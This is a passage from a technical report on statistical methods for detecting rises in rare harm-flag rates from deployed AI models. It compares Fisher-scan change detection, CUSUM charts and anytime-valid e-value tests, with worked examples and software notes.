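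Smoothing does weaken the response to sudden, large jumps. In the simulations, λ = 0.1 was slightly faster than λ = 0.3 at detecting small changes and slightly slower for large ones. When the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.9 after 300 observations, the average delay was 4.5 observations with λ = 0.1 and 3.9 with λ = 0.3. Ross recommends λ = 0.1 as generally suitable for any stream.

The monitor raises an alarm when the largest smoothed score exceeds a threshold, h_t, which depends on how many observations have arrived. Ross and colleagues aim to set h_t so that, if there has been no alarm yet, each new observation has the same small probability, α, of causing a false one. The average number of observations until a false alarm, ARL0, is then 1/α, so α = 0.002 gives an ARL0 of 500.

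No formula gives these thresholds, and Ross and colleagues find them by simulation:

1. Generate one million streams of 2,000 flags each, with a constant failure rate of 0.5.
2. At the first time step, set the threshold so that a fraction α of the streams exceeds it.
3. Remove those streams, because their monitors have already raised an alarm.
4. Move to the next time step, set its threshold from the surviving streams, and continue to the end.

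For an ARL0 of 500 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.932 after 50 observations, 0.959 after 100 and 0.977 after 2,000. It changes little between 1,000 and 2,000, so Ross and colleagues suggest keeping the last value from then on. The simulation takes hours but only has to run once. Its late thresholds are less precise than its size suggests, because only about 18,000 of the million streams remain by the end, and the last threshold depends on the highest 36 or so values.

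The choice of 0.5 needs justification because the method is meant for an unknown failure rate. Given the total number of failures, Fisher's p-value at one split doesn't depend on the rate, but the total does, and so does the distribution of the largest score. Ideally the thresholds would depend on the observed failures, but a stream of n flags has 2^n possible forms, too many to store a threshold sequence for each. Ross and colleagues use 0.5 because, they say, scores are generally highest there, so the thresholds should give fewer false alarms at any other rate. They offer no proof, but their simulations at seven rates from 0.01 to 0.5 support the assumption. The ARL0 never fell below its target of 500 and was well above it at the lowest rate. Support for the scheme's stated ARL0 therefore comes from simulation, not from the exactness of Fisher's test.

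The thresholds fit serious AI failures poorly because such failures are rare. When the newest output is a flag, the split that isolates it has a p-value equal to the share of all outputs that have failed so far. That p-value is 0.5 when half of outputs have failed, but 0.0001 when 1 in 10,000 have, even if the failure rate hasn't changed. Smoothing weakens this effect without removing it. In the example, the first flag comes after 6,999 clean outputs and produces a smoothed score of 0.9986. This exceeds the published threshold of 0.9984 for an ARL0 of 5,000, so the monitor would have raised an alarm at that flag and never reached output 30,000.

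### Keeping the scan fast

At output 30,000, the scan tests 29,999 possible change points, which brings the total to about 450 million tests. Ross and colleagues reduce this computation in two ways.

They calculate each probability from a neighboring one instead of starting afresh. Let s_k be the number of flags among the first k outputs and s_t the number among all t. When the split moves forward by one output, the probability of the observed early count changes by a factor of

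(s_t − s_k)(k + 1) / [(s_k + 1)(t − k)] if that output is a flag, and

(t − s_t − k + s_k)(k + 1) / [(k − s_k + 1)(t − k)] if it is clean.

A similar pair of factors applies when a new output arrives and the split stays where it is. The published version of that pair contains errors. The correct factors are

(s_t + 1)(t + 1 − k) / [(s_t + 1 − s_k)(t + 1)] if the new output is a flag, and

If observation t + 1 is clean, the hypergeometric probability of the observed table for a split after observation k is multiplied by (t + 1 − s_t)(t + 1 − k) / [(t + 1 − s_t − k + s_k)(t + 1)], where s_k and s_t are the numbers of failures in the first k and first t observations.

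Each factor updates the probability of one count, but the p-value also includes the probabilities of all smaller counts. Similar ratios give those probabilities, and with two early flags there are only two to add, for counts of zero and one.

The computation per observation still grows with the length of the stream, so Ross and colleagues also limit the search for change points to a window of the most recent w outputs. For everything older, the monitor stores only the number of outputs and the number of flags, which it counts in the early group. Fisher's test uses only totals, so scores inside the window are exactly what they would be without it. The window does exclude change points more than w outputs old, and for rare failures this matters more than Ross and colleagues suggest. In the running example, even a CUSUM with the correct baseline takes 13,700 outputs on average to detect the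 rise, so the change point would often leave a window of a few thousand outputs before enough failures had arrived to detect it.

Rare failures also allow a simpler shortcut. As the split moves through a run of clean outputs, the early group gains exposure without gaining failures, so F rises until the next flag. The highest score must therefore lie just before a flag. A new clean output never raises the score at any split, so once the threshold has settled, only a new flag can trigger an alarm. Without smoothing, an operator with seven flags can run the whole scan with seven tests and needs to repeat it only when the eighth flag arrives. The computation required is therefore not a serious objection to the method for this kind of data.

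### The contest with CUSUM

Ross and colleagues compared the scan with CUSUM charts on 20,000 simulated streams for each combination of old rate, new rate and change point. They set both monitors to an ARL0 of about 500. One CUSUM used the true old and new rates. For changes after 50 observations, they also tried a CUSUM with both rates set 0.1 too high. The table shows some of the average delays, in observations, with λ = 0.1 for the scan.

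| Rise in failure rate | After 300: Fisher scan | After 300: CUSUM, true rates | After 50: Fisher scan | After 50: CUSUM, true rates | After 50: CUSUM, rates 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 55.6 | 43.9 | 163.2 | 43.7 | 497.0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 21.4 | 19.5 | 41.8 | 19.4 | 70.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 34.1 | 31.0 | 84.0 | 30.8 | 89.0 |

With 300 observations before the change, the scan needs only two more observations than the best possible chart to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.3, even though it starts with no information about either rate. The gap is wider for small changes, and the scan needs 27% more observations than the best chart to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

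With only 50 observations before the change, the scan is much slower, and more data after the change can't fully make up for it. At a rate of 0.1, the first 50 observations contain five failures on average. Suppose the rate then rises to 0.2 and the stream continues for so long that the new rate is known almost perfectly. The chance of five or fewer failures in 50 observations at a rate of 0.2 is 4.8%, so the score at the true change point can't rise much above 0.952, and the threshold is about 0.977. The score there can cross the threshold only if the first 50 observations contain four failures or fewer, which happens in 43% of streams. In the others, the scan detects the change only if chance variation produces a high enough score at another candidate change point. This explains why the delay averages 163 observations and why its standard deviation, 186, is even larger.

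Ross and colleagues regard the true-rate CUSUM as an unattainable ideal and consider the CUSUM with wrong rates the fairer comparison. They conclude that the scan beats the CUSUM with wrong rates for every pair of rates they tried. This holds for λ = 0.1, though the margin is small when the rate changes from 0.4 to 0.6. With λ = 0.3, the scan takes 96.8 observations to detect that change and the CUSUM takes 89.0.

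A better reason to be careful with this result is that Ross and colleagues tried only baselines that were too high. With such a baseline, the failure rate can rise without exceeding the rate the CUSUM assumes is normal, as in the running example. A chart tuned for a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 assumes a baseline of 0.2, so its delay of 497.0 observations for a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is the wait for a false alarm, which is about 500 observations by design. The same chart would also give far fewer false alarms than the scan while the true rate was 0.1, so the two monitors no longer had the same ARL0.

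An underestimated baseline multiplies false alarms instead. If a CUSUM is tuned for a rise from 0.1 to 0.3, k is 0.186. If the true old rate is 0.2, which is above k, the score climbs on average before anything has changed. That chart would look excellent if judged by delay alone. The comparison therefore leaves out the more damaging error, which is also the one that most favors the Fisher scan. A fuller test would have strengthened the case for the scan on false alarms and probably weakened it on delay.

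The size of the error is also debatable. Ross and colleagues call a misspecification of 0.1 small, but it doubles the baseline when the old rate is 0.1. An operator who estimated that rate from 50 observations would overestimate it by that much only about 2.5% of the time, or about 10% of the time if the old rate were 0.4. The most informative comparison would have been with a CUSUM whose baseline was estimated from the same 50 or 300 observations that the scan used, and so could be too high or too low, but Ross and colleagues did not include one.

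They also state that their results carry over to other choices of ARL0, which is doubtful for early changes. When the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 after 50 observations and ARL0 is 500, about 6% of streams have so many failures in the first 50 observations that the score at the true change point cannot cross the threshold. At an ARL0 of 5,000, the threshold is 0.998 and the share is 38%. A CUSUM with the right rates has no such limit on its score, and a stricter ARL0 only delays its detection somewhat. The scan should therefore fall further behind the CUSUM as ARL0 rises.

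An ARL0 of 500 is very short. With a constant false-alarm probability of 0.002, about 45% of monitors would raise a false alarm within the first 300 observations, and the reported delays exclude those streams. Ross later measured the trade-off between delay and false alarms for a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 after 100 observations, with 100 simulated streams per setting. Raising the ARL0 from 100 to 1,000 increased the average delay from 18 to 61 observations and reduced the share of streams with a false alarm before the change from 54% to 8%.

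Finally, the contest measured delays only for old rates of 0.1 to 0.4, at least a thousand times the rate in the running example. Counting failures instead of observations allows a rough comparison. At a rate of 0.1, the 300 observations contain about 30 failures and the 50 observations about five. At 1 failure in 10,000, an operator who checks 10,000 outputs a month would need two and a half years to collect 30 failures and five months to collect five. The scan did well only with the longer record, and an operator with two flags before an update has less information than the scan had when it did badly.

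### Software

Ross wrote and maintains cpm, a free package for R that runs the scan. The University of Edinburgh still listed it in April 2025. The package stores the simulated thresholds, so an operator only has to supply the flags and choose an ARL0. One function stops at the first alarm, and another restarts after each alarm to look for further changes. A third tests a finished record once, which suits an operator who reviews the flags at the end of a quarter, for example. Its stored thresholds cover false-alarm probabilities from 5% down to 0.1%, but only for records shorter than 10,000 observations.

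*Sequential and Batch Change Detection Using Parametric and Nonparametric Methods* (Ross, 2020), the package's manual, lists the limits of the Fisher version. Unlike the package's other tests, the Fisher version detects only increases, and λ must be 0.1 or 0.3. Monitoring can't begin before the 20th observation. The largest available ARL0 is 50,000 observations, or five months for an operator who checks 10,000 outputs a month. The CUSUM in the running example had an ARL0 of 2.7 million. To match it, the operator would have to simulate new thresholds, using streams far longer than the 2,000 observations in the original study and a failure rate well below 0.5.

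Python users are more likely to come across Alibi Detect, Seldon's monitoring library. Its *Online Fisher's Exact Test* credits Ross and colleagues for the detector's method of setting thresholds, and recommends the detector for tracking how often a deployed model's predictions are wrong. Despite the shared name, the detector solves a different problem. The user supplies a large reference sample of flags and one or more window lengths. After each new observation, the detector applies Fisher's test to the reference sample and the most recent window, without searching for a change point or adding new data to the reference sample.

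With one window length, the scan is a counting rule. The reference sample and window size are fixed, so the score depends only on the number of flags in the window, apart from a small effect of smoothing. The detector raises an alarm when that number is high enough. With a window of 10,000 outputs, it is a sliding version of the block rule from the running example.

It also makes the method depend on a baseline again. According to its source code, Seldon's detector sets its thresholds by simulating streams at exactly the failure rate in the reference sample. Fisher's test allows for the uncertainty in a reference sample of 2 flags in 20,000, but the simulation treats 1 in 10,000 as the true rate. If the true rate is twice that, false alarms multiply much as they do for the block rule. If the reference sample contains no failures, the code stops with an error.

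The detector handles the problem of too few possible scores by randomizing ties. When a score exactly equals the threshold, it raises an alarm at random, with a probability chosen to bring the false-alarm rate to its target. The drawback is that two operators with identical data can get different results. The simulation also takes a lot of computation when failures are rare. Seldon recommends simulating at least ten times as many streams as the target number of observations between false alarms. For a target of 2.7 million and a window of 10,000, that means 27 million streams of nearly 20,000 flags each.

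Seldon also offers a version without the moving window, *Fisher's Exact Test*, which compares one batch of flags with the reference sample. An operator could use it for a single comparison at a known release date.

### Use on language models

No one appears to have published a Fisher scan of harm flags from a language model. Researchers do use Fisher's test to compare model versions when they choose the comparisons in advance. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to check whether further training had changed which questions a model could answer. The study made 4,848 before-and-after comparisons, with 32 attempts at a question by each version, and found 32 changes after adjusting for the number of tests, all in coding questions. The paper cautions that 32 attempts are too few to reveal small changes, even though successes and failures are far more evenly balanced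 on such questions than in a stream of rare harms. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) used the test to compare false-positive rates in a defect-detection task between the first and last of five generations of Anthropic models.

The closest published work on data resembling a live stream uses other tests. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) studied a system that saves language-model answers and reuses them for similar questions. Its monitors tracked yes-or-no labels recording whether borderline saved answers would have been correct. A shift in the rate of correct answers had apparently spoiled the system's retraining for one of two brands. One monitor used a large-sample test of two proportions to compare each of eight successive blocks of labels with the training period. The other used the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM that processes one label at a time.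 Neither raised a false alarm for the brand whose rate was stable. Both needed a training period to set the baseline, and the study ran them on stored data from only two brands, so it offers little guidance for an operator with no baseline and few failures.

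## The case for tests built for continuous looking

The operator of a deployed model usually checks its failure flags more than once, perhaps every day and again after a complaint, and may stop when the numbers seem settled. Fisher's p-value is exact for a single comparison planned in advance, but the Fisher scan's thresholds come from simulations. A third group of statisticians starts by requiring an exact, not asymptotic, proof that false alarms stay within the promised limit whatever the old failure rate was, however often the operator looks, and for whatever reason the operator stops. They call methods with this guarantee anytime-valid and build most of them on e-values.

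### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate has changed. If the rate has not changed, the odds are fair or worse, so the gambler has at most $1 on average. The chance of having $20 or more at any one moment is then at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would push the average above $1.

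Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, extends this limit from one moment to all of them. If E_t is the gambler's money after t observations, then with no change

P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

If more than 1 in 20 gamblers who started with $1 ever reached $20, stopping there would leave them with more than $1 on average, which no strategy can do in a fair game. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 can therefore check the result after every output, for as long as they like, and stop for any reason, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

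The likelihood ratio that CUSUM uses is an e-value when the operator knows the old failure rate θ0, because its average at that rate is 1. If the failure rate is constant but higher than θ0, the average exceeds 1 and the guarantee on false alarms fails. When the baseline is unknown, the operator needs an e-value whose average is at most 1 for every possible constant rate.

### Comparing old outputs with new ones

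Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2022), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, give such a bet for a known release date. The operator groups the outputs into blocks, each with a fixed number of old outputs and a fixed number of new ones, and guesses an old rate and a new rate. The e-value for a block is

The test multiplies the likelihood of the old flags at the guessed old rate by the likelihood of the new flags at the guessed new rate, then divides the result by the likelihood of all the flags at the average rate.

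The average in the denominator weights each guess by its share of the outputs in the block. The running evidence is the product of the e-values of successive blocks.

The running example has 20,000 old outputs and 10,000 new ones, so each block has two old outputs and one new one. With guessed failure rates of 1 in 10,000 for old outputs and 5 in 10,000 for new ones, the average rate in a block is (1 + 1 + 5)/3, or about 2.33 in 10,000. A failure among the new outputs multiplies the evidence by 5/2.33, or about 2.14. A failure among the old outputs multiplies it by 1/2.33, or about 0.43. Clean outputs have factors very close to 1, and in a block with no failures they multiply to almost exactly 1.

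This bet is safe at every baseline. To see why, suppose that old and new outputs share some failure rate θ. Let A be the average factor for an old output at that rate and B the average factor for a new one. Because the denominator uses the weighted average of the two guesses, (A + A + B)/3 is 1, whatever θ is. The average e-value of the block is A × A × B. Three nonnegative numbers with a mean of 1 cannot have a product above 1, so the average e-value is at most 1. Turner and colleagues prove the same for blocks of any size. They also prove that, for yes-or-no data, no other e-value makes the evidence grow faster on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, if the guesses are right.

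The table shows how the evidence changes during the example. Each new output enters the calculation with two old ones, so the flag at old output 7,000 enters with new output 3,500.

| New outputs so far | Flag that enters | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | new | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | new | 4.6 |
| 3,500 | old | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | new | 4.2 |
| 7,000 | new | 9.0 |
| 7,500 | old | 3.9 |
| 9,000 | new | 8.3 |

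The evidence ends at 8.3 and always stays well below the 20 that a 5% limit requires. Better guesses would not have helped, because when failures are rare the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two guessed rates, and a ratio of 5 gives the highest possible value for these counts. Guessed rates per 10,000 of 1 and 2 would have given 4.3, and rates of 1 and 10 would have given 6.1.

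Because of this dependence on the ratio, the operator has to guess only the size of the rise, not the baseline. The unknown rate drops out for much the same reason as in Fisher's test. If a block contains one failure and nothing has changed, the chance that the failure is the new output is 1 in 3. After a fivefold rise, the chance is 5 in 7. Dividing 5/7 by 1/3 gives the factor of 2.14.

### What the operator has to fix in advance

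The guarantee applies to a procedure chosen before its results are known. This is easy to get wrong with old data, because the old flags are already on file. Before looking at them, the operator has to settle the number of old and new outputs in each block, the order in which old outputs enter the blocks, and the guessed rates. The choices for a later block may depend on the flags in earlier, completed blocks, but not on that block's own flags.

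The operator also has to decide to run the test before seeing any of the outputs it uses. Suppose an operator starts the test only because the last 20,000 outputs contained no failures. Four new failures are then enough to raise the evidence to 21. If the true rate was 2.33 in 10,000 throughout, the next 10,000 outputs have a 21% chance of containing at least four, so the chance of a false alarm is far above the 5% limit. Ville's inequality still holds, because the limit is an average over all the records the operator could have had, and such clean records are rare at that rate.

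The block size also limits how long the test can run. With two old outputs for each new one, 20,000 old outputs are enough for 10,000 new ones, and the operator can get more only by keeping the old model running beside its successor. With one old output for every two new ones, the test could continue to 40,000 new outputs, but each new failure would multiply the evidence by only 1.36.

An operator who has no idea how large the rise might be can estimate the rates from the data. Turner and colleagues give both rates the same vague prior and, for each block, use the estimates from the earlier blocks. The prior they recommend, tuned for groups of equal size, is equivalent to adding 0.18 of a failure and 0.18 of a clean output to each group. This method keeps the guarantee but weakens the evidence considerably when there are so few failures. In the running example, the evidence would end at about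 1.2 instead of 8.3. Most of the loss comes from the first old flag, which cuts the evidence to about a ninth of its previous value. At that point, the estimates are based on two new failures and no old ones.

Some operators will want to ignore small increases. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) extends the e-value to this case by replacing the single average rate in the denominator with the pair of tolerated rates that best fits the guesses. If the operator tolerates anything up to a doubling, that pair is 1.75 and 3.5 in 10,000. Each new failure then multiplies the evidence by 1.43 and each old one by 0.57, so the e-value in the example is 1.9. The seven flags are modest evidence of a rise and almost no evidence that the rate more than doubled. Testing every possible size of increase in this way also gives a confidence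 interval for the increase that stays valid however often the operator checks it.

### Searching for an unknown date

The two-sample e-value needs a release date. To detect a silent change, the operator needs a bet against the claim that the failure rate is constant over the whole stream. Researchers have proposed several such bets, which differ in their guarantees as well as their methods.

*Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (Vovk, 2021) describes a test based on ranks. The method ranks each new output among all the outputs so far, with failures first and ties broken at random, and divides the rank by the number of outputs. If 2% of outputs so far have failed, a new failure gets a random number between 0 and 0.02, and a clean output gets one between 0.02 and 1. As long as the failure rate is constant, these numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever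 the rate is. If the rate rises, there are too many low numbers, and a gambler can profit by betting on them.

A simple bet pays b/a if the number is at most a, and (1 − b)/(1 − a) otherwise. It is fair for any a and b, and it makes money if the share of numbers below a is close to b instead of a. Vovk's version divides its capital among 9,801 such bets, one for each pair of a and b from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. It starts with all the money in reserve and spreads one thousandth of the remaining reserve over the bets after each observation, so that some money is still available whenever the change comes.

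Vovk tested the method on 10,000 observations in which the failure rate rose from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through. The final evidence was 7.85 × 10^194. The best possible bet of this type, placed by someone who knew both rates and the date of the change, reached 10^255.84. The likelihood of the data under the true rates and date, divided by their likelihood under the best-fitting constant rate, was 10^258.93, which is a rough guide to the best that any method could do. On a logarithmic scale, the method reached about three quarters of either figure without using the true rates or the date.

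This is an impressive result for a stream with about 2,500 failures, but it measures final evidence, not delay, and the settings do not suit rare harms. The narrowest bet is on numbers below 0.01. At a failure rate of 5 in 10,000, clean outputs with numbers that low would outnumber failures by about twenty to one and hide them. An operator would need much finer bets and a much slower release of the sleeping money. Even better settings would not help enough in the running example, where Vovk's rough guide to the best attainable evidence is 8.3 at output 30,000, the same as the two-sample e-value, and never exceeds 11.

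*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) proposes a method that compares two confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true rate with probability at least 1 − α. The first sequence runs forward from the first output, and after each new output the method builds a second that runs backward from the newest. Both should contain the same rate until a change, after which they settle around different rates. The method raises an alarm when they no longer overlap. To catch only increases, the operator can compare an upper limit on the early rate with a lower limit on the recent rate, which Shekhar and Ramdas suggest for detecting when a deployed model's errors become more harmful.

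Their guarantee is an ARL0 of at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. To guarantee the running example's 2.7 million outputs, α has to be about 1 in 5 million, which makes the intervals very wide. After 2 flags in 20,000 outputs, even an ordinary upper limit at that level, with no allowance for repeated looks, would put the old rate at up to 10.5 in 10,000. That is twice the new rate, so the old and new intervals would overlap however long the operator waited. Their simulated data contained far more information about the change. In one simulation, the mean of bell-curve data rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and in the run they illustrate, the alarm came 464 observations later.

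Shekhar and Ramdas also describe a simpler detector that uses only the forward sequence and stops when two of its intervals do not overlap. It limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α, which is a stronger guarantee. But the new outputs must shift the average of the whole stream, so the delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of outputs before the change. With the backward sequence, the bound on the average delay does not grow with that number.

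The closest relative of the Fisher scan comes from research on recommender systems and other programs that keep choosing among options whose payoffs can change. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, also try every split of the stream. For each split they compare the likelihood of the flags when each side has its own best-fitting rate with their likelihood at a single best-fitting rate. For a split after output s of n, the logarithm of this ratio is

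s × kl(m1, m) + (n − s) × kl(m2, m),

where m1 and m2 are the failure rates on the two sides, m is the overall rate, and kl(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log[(1 − x)/(1 − y)]. The alarm sounds when the largest value over all the splits reaches a limit that grows slowly with n.

Besson and colleagues prove that, with the right limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ. The Fisher scan has no such proof. The result also covers any independent measurements between 0 and 1 with a constant mean, so an operator could apply it to a classifier's numerical harm scores. The operator doesn't have to specify in advance how large a change to look for. The guarantee still holds if the operator skips some splits or looks to save computation.

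The proved limit is hard to reach, though. At output 30,000, with δ at 5%, it is about 57, while the best split in the running example, just before the third flag, scores 2.5. Besson and colleagues consider their limit somewhat conservative and recommend a shorter formula in practice, which gives 18.5. They base that recommendation on simulations, so an operator who follows it has much the same kind of support as a user of the Fisher scan.

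### Recent work on unknown baselines

Saha and Ramdas published the newest general method in July 2026. For every candidate constant rate R, they start a new bet against R at each observation. At any moment, they add up the current values of all the bets against R, then take the smallest total across all the candidates. This smallest total becomes large only when every constant rate fits the stream badly. Raising an alarm when it reaches A gives an ARL0 of at least A whatever the true rate is, without relying on large-sample approximations.

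The method also limits early false alarms. The chance of one within the first m observations is at most m/A, so with A at 2.7 million it is at most 37% in the first million outputs and 0.4% in the first 10,000. An ARL0 alone gives no such limit. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first output 90% of the time, and otherwise never did, would have an infinite ARL0. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out this weakness and adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by fixed times to the usual ARL0 requirement.

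Operators can also limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm by giving the bets shrinking initial stakes that add up to no more than $1. Saha and Ramdas suggest stakes that fall slightly faster than 1/s for the bet that starts at observation s, so a bet that starts at output 20,001 gets about one four-millionth of the capital. Several thousand neighboring bets would make similar gains, so the handicap is smaller than that figure suggests, but it still makes detection slower under this stricter limit on a long stream.

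Earlier general methods required the operator to say in advance which rates count as "before" and which as "after". Saha and Ramdas drop that requirement and show that, under suitable conditions, the delay is close to the best possible when false alarms are very rare and the change comes late. The false-alarm guarantee is exact, but the delay result is asymptotic, like Lorden's theorem about CUSUM. For an AI operator, the important condition is that the change comes late, because the candidate rates include the new rate itself, and only outputs from before the change can provide evidence against that rate.

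### When the operator has a ceiling on the old rate

The earlier methods that needed this division into "before" and "after" are the e-detectors of Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*. An e-detector is a running score whose average, at whatever moment the operator stops, is no more than the average number of observations up to that moment, as long as nothing has changed. An alarm at a score of A therefore cannot come, on average, before A observations. One simple version updates the score with each output by the rule

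M_n = L_n × (M_(n−1) + 1),

where L_n is a factor with an average of at most 1 at every acceptable old rate. The operator has to say which old rates are acceptable. For an operator who knows nothing about the old rate this is no help, because any rate could be acceptable, including the one the operator hopes to detect.

Often, however, the operator knows the highest acceptable rate, because a supplier promised it in a contract or the company set it as a condition of release. Suppose the promised rate is at most 2 failures in 10,000 outputs, and the operator wants to detect a rate of 5 in 10,000. L_n is then the likelihood ratio of the 5-in-10,000 rate to the 2-in-10,000 rate. It multiplies the score by 2.5 at each failure and lowers it slightly at each clean output. Its average is exactly 1 at the promised rate and below 1 at any lower rate, so the guarantee holds for every rate up to the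 promised one. In the running example, the score would peak at about 60,000 on the seventh flag. That is enough for an alarm if the operator accepts a guaranteed ARL0 of 60,000 outputs, or six months, but far short of 2.7 million.

Unlike the others, this monitor detects only failure rates above the promised limit. It would not signal if the rate rose from 0.2 to 1 in 10,000, because both are within that limit. For many operators that is the right behavior. Shin and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They took an average margin of −1 point or worse as the old state and +1 or better as the new one, and set the ARL0 to 1,000 games. The detector signaled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. The method needed no model of how the scores vary, only a generous limit of 80 points on the margin of any one game.

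*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) applies a related idea to a language-model service that is updated repeatedly. The service answers each question with a set of candidate answers, and a miss is a set that leaves out the correct one. For each new configuration, the operator draws fresh labeled questions and uses them to compute an allowance, an upper limit on the miss rate that holds with high probability. A gambler then bets that the miss rate exceeds the allowance, gaining money on each miss and losing money on each correct set. The gambler's money carries over from one configuration to the next. Dubey and Huo prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of two preset error probabilities, one for the betting and one for allowances that are wrong by chance, no matter how many updates the operator makes.

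The monitor was tested by replaying stored scores from a Qwen2.5 model on a set of exam questions, with a total budget of 5%. It raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where an independent audit rated the shift harmful, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. Carrying evidence across updates is attractive when each version lasts only two months and produces two flags, because no single version has to supply enough evidence by itself.

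The difficult part is setting the allowance. Dubey and Huo aimed for a miss rate of 10%, and 100 labeled questions were enough to certify an allowance of 17.5%. Rare harms require far more data. To certify a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an operator would have to check about 30,000 outputs of each new version and find no failures. At 10,000 checks a month, that would take three months, which is probably longer than the version will last. For serious harms, the operator will usually have to base the allowance on a promise or a policy.

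### The price in power

Protection against every possible stopping rule reduces a test's power to detect a change. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid p-value, so the 8.3 in the running example corresponds to a p-value of 0.12, while Fisher's test gave 0.045 for the same table. If the true failure rate rises from 1 to 5 in 10,000, a single Fisher test at the 5% level, run after 20,000 old and 10,000 new outputs, detects the rise about 57% of the time. The two-sample e-value reaches 20 at some point in the same period about 37% of the time, even with the ratio of the rates guessed correctly.

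Defenders of e-values reply that the 57% applies to an operator who looks exactly once, on a day chosen in advance. Few operators of a live system do that, and Turner and colleagues note that Fisher's test loses its guarantee when the operator repeats it and chooses when to stop based on the results. They also argue that it is fairer to compare how much data each method uses on average, because an e-value lets an experimenter stop early when the difference is clear. In their simulations, which aimed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the e-value with rates learned from the data needed about as many observations on average as an experimenter would have to plan for with Fisher's test. It needed considerably fewer when the size of the difference was correctly known in advance.

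Tests built for continuous looking save data on average, but the savings come from streams where the evidence builds quickly. In other streams, an operator waiting for rare harms has to be ready to collect more data than Fisher's test would require, which may be impossible if the stock of old outputs is fixed.

A stronger part of the reply is that an e-value of 8.3 can still be combined with later evidence. An operator who gets a p-value of 0.06 cannot simply add more data and test again. E-values from separate data can be multiplied, even when the decision to collect the second set depended on the first. The two sets don't need to share a baseline, because each e-value averages at most 1 when the rate is unchanged, whatever that rate is. Suppose the same update went out in a second product with its own users and failure rate. An e-value of only 2.5 there would bring the combined e-value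 above 20. That alarm would mean that the rate changed in at least one of the products. Pooling the raw counts would be riskier, because a shift in traffic toward the product that fails more often could look like a rise in the failure rate.

Turner and colleagues' real example has about as few events as a stream of rare harms. A Swedish trial compared inducing labor at 41 weeks of pregnancy with waiting until 42 weeks. The researchers stopped it early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the later group and none among 1,381 in the earlier one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.015, but that assumes the researchers had fixed those group sizes in advance, which they had not. The order of events was not available, so Turner and colleagues simulated 1,000 possible orders. They took their guessed rates from a large earlier review of stillbirths, which implied about 1 in 10,000 in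 one group and 33 in 10,000 in the other. In all 1,000 orders, the evidence passed 20 before the sixth stillbirth.

This is because, with equal groups and those guesses, each stillbirth in the later group multiplies the evidence by 1.94, so the fifth brings it to 27. Unlike the operator in the running example, that trial had a good guess at the rates from earlier research and no events in its comparison group. Under the same assumptions, a single stillbirth in the earlier group would have divided the evidence by about 17.

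## Whether Fisher's test stays exact when it is repeated

Fisher's test keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit for a single comparison if the operator fixes both the split and the time of the test in advance. The Fisher scan searches over test times because the operator repeats the test as outputs arrive, and over splits because the operator does not know when the model changed. Each search makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, and the proof behind Fisher's test covers neither. Exact methods exist for finished records and for tests at planned times, but nobody has proved that the live scan stays within its stated false-alarm rate.

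### How much each search adds

Turner and colleagues simulated the effect of repeating Fisher's test as data arrive. They generated 1,000 pairs of streams, each 1,000 observations long, with a failure rate of 0.1 in every stream. After each new pair of observations, they ran the test at the 5% level on all the data so far and recorded the share of stream pairs for which it had given a significant result at least once. Every such result was a false alarm, because the failure rates were equal. The share of stream pairs with a false alarm "increases quickly" as the streams grow, while the false-alarm rate of Turner and colleagues' e-values on the same kind of data stayed bounded.

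For normally distributed data tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five equally spaced looks at the data, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. It approaches 100% if both groups keep growing and the looks never stop. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) traces this result to a 1969 paper by Armitage and colleagues, and says the biggest drawback of a test designed for a fixed sample size is that it can be used only once.

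When flags are rare, one run of Fisher's test gives a false alarm less often than its 5% threshold allows, but repeating the test can still push the false alarm rate above 5%. Suppose the failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000 for the operator with 20,000 old outputs and a known release date. A single test after 10,000 new outputs gives a false alarm about 1.7% of the time. Testing after every new flag during the same period raises the chance of a false alarm to about 8%. Many of these alarms occur when the old outputs happen to contain no flags, because one flag among the first 1,052 new outputs then gives a p-value of 5% or less.

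Searching over dates can raise the false-alarm rate as much as repeated testing does, even if the operator looks at the data only once. Suppose an operator has a finished record of 30,000 outputs with seven flags, runs the test at every possible split, and reports a rise if the lowest p-value is 5% or less. If the rate never changed, this operator will report a rise about 20% of the time.

### What the scan's thresholds guarantee

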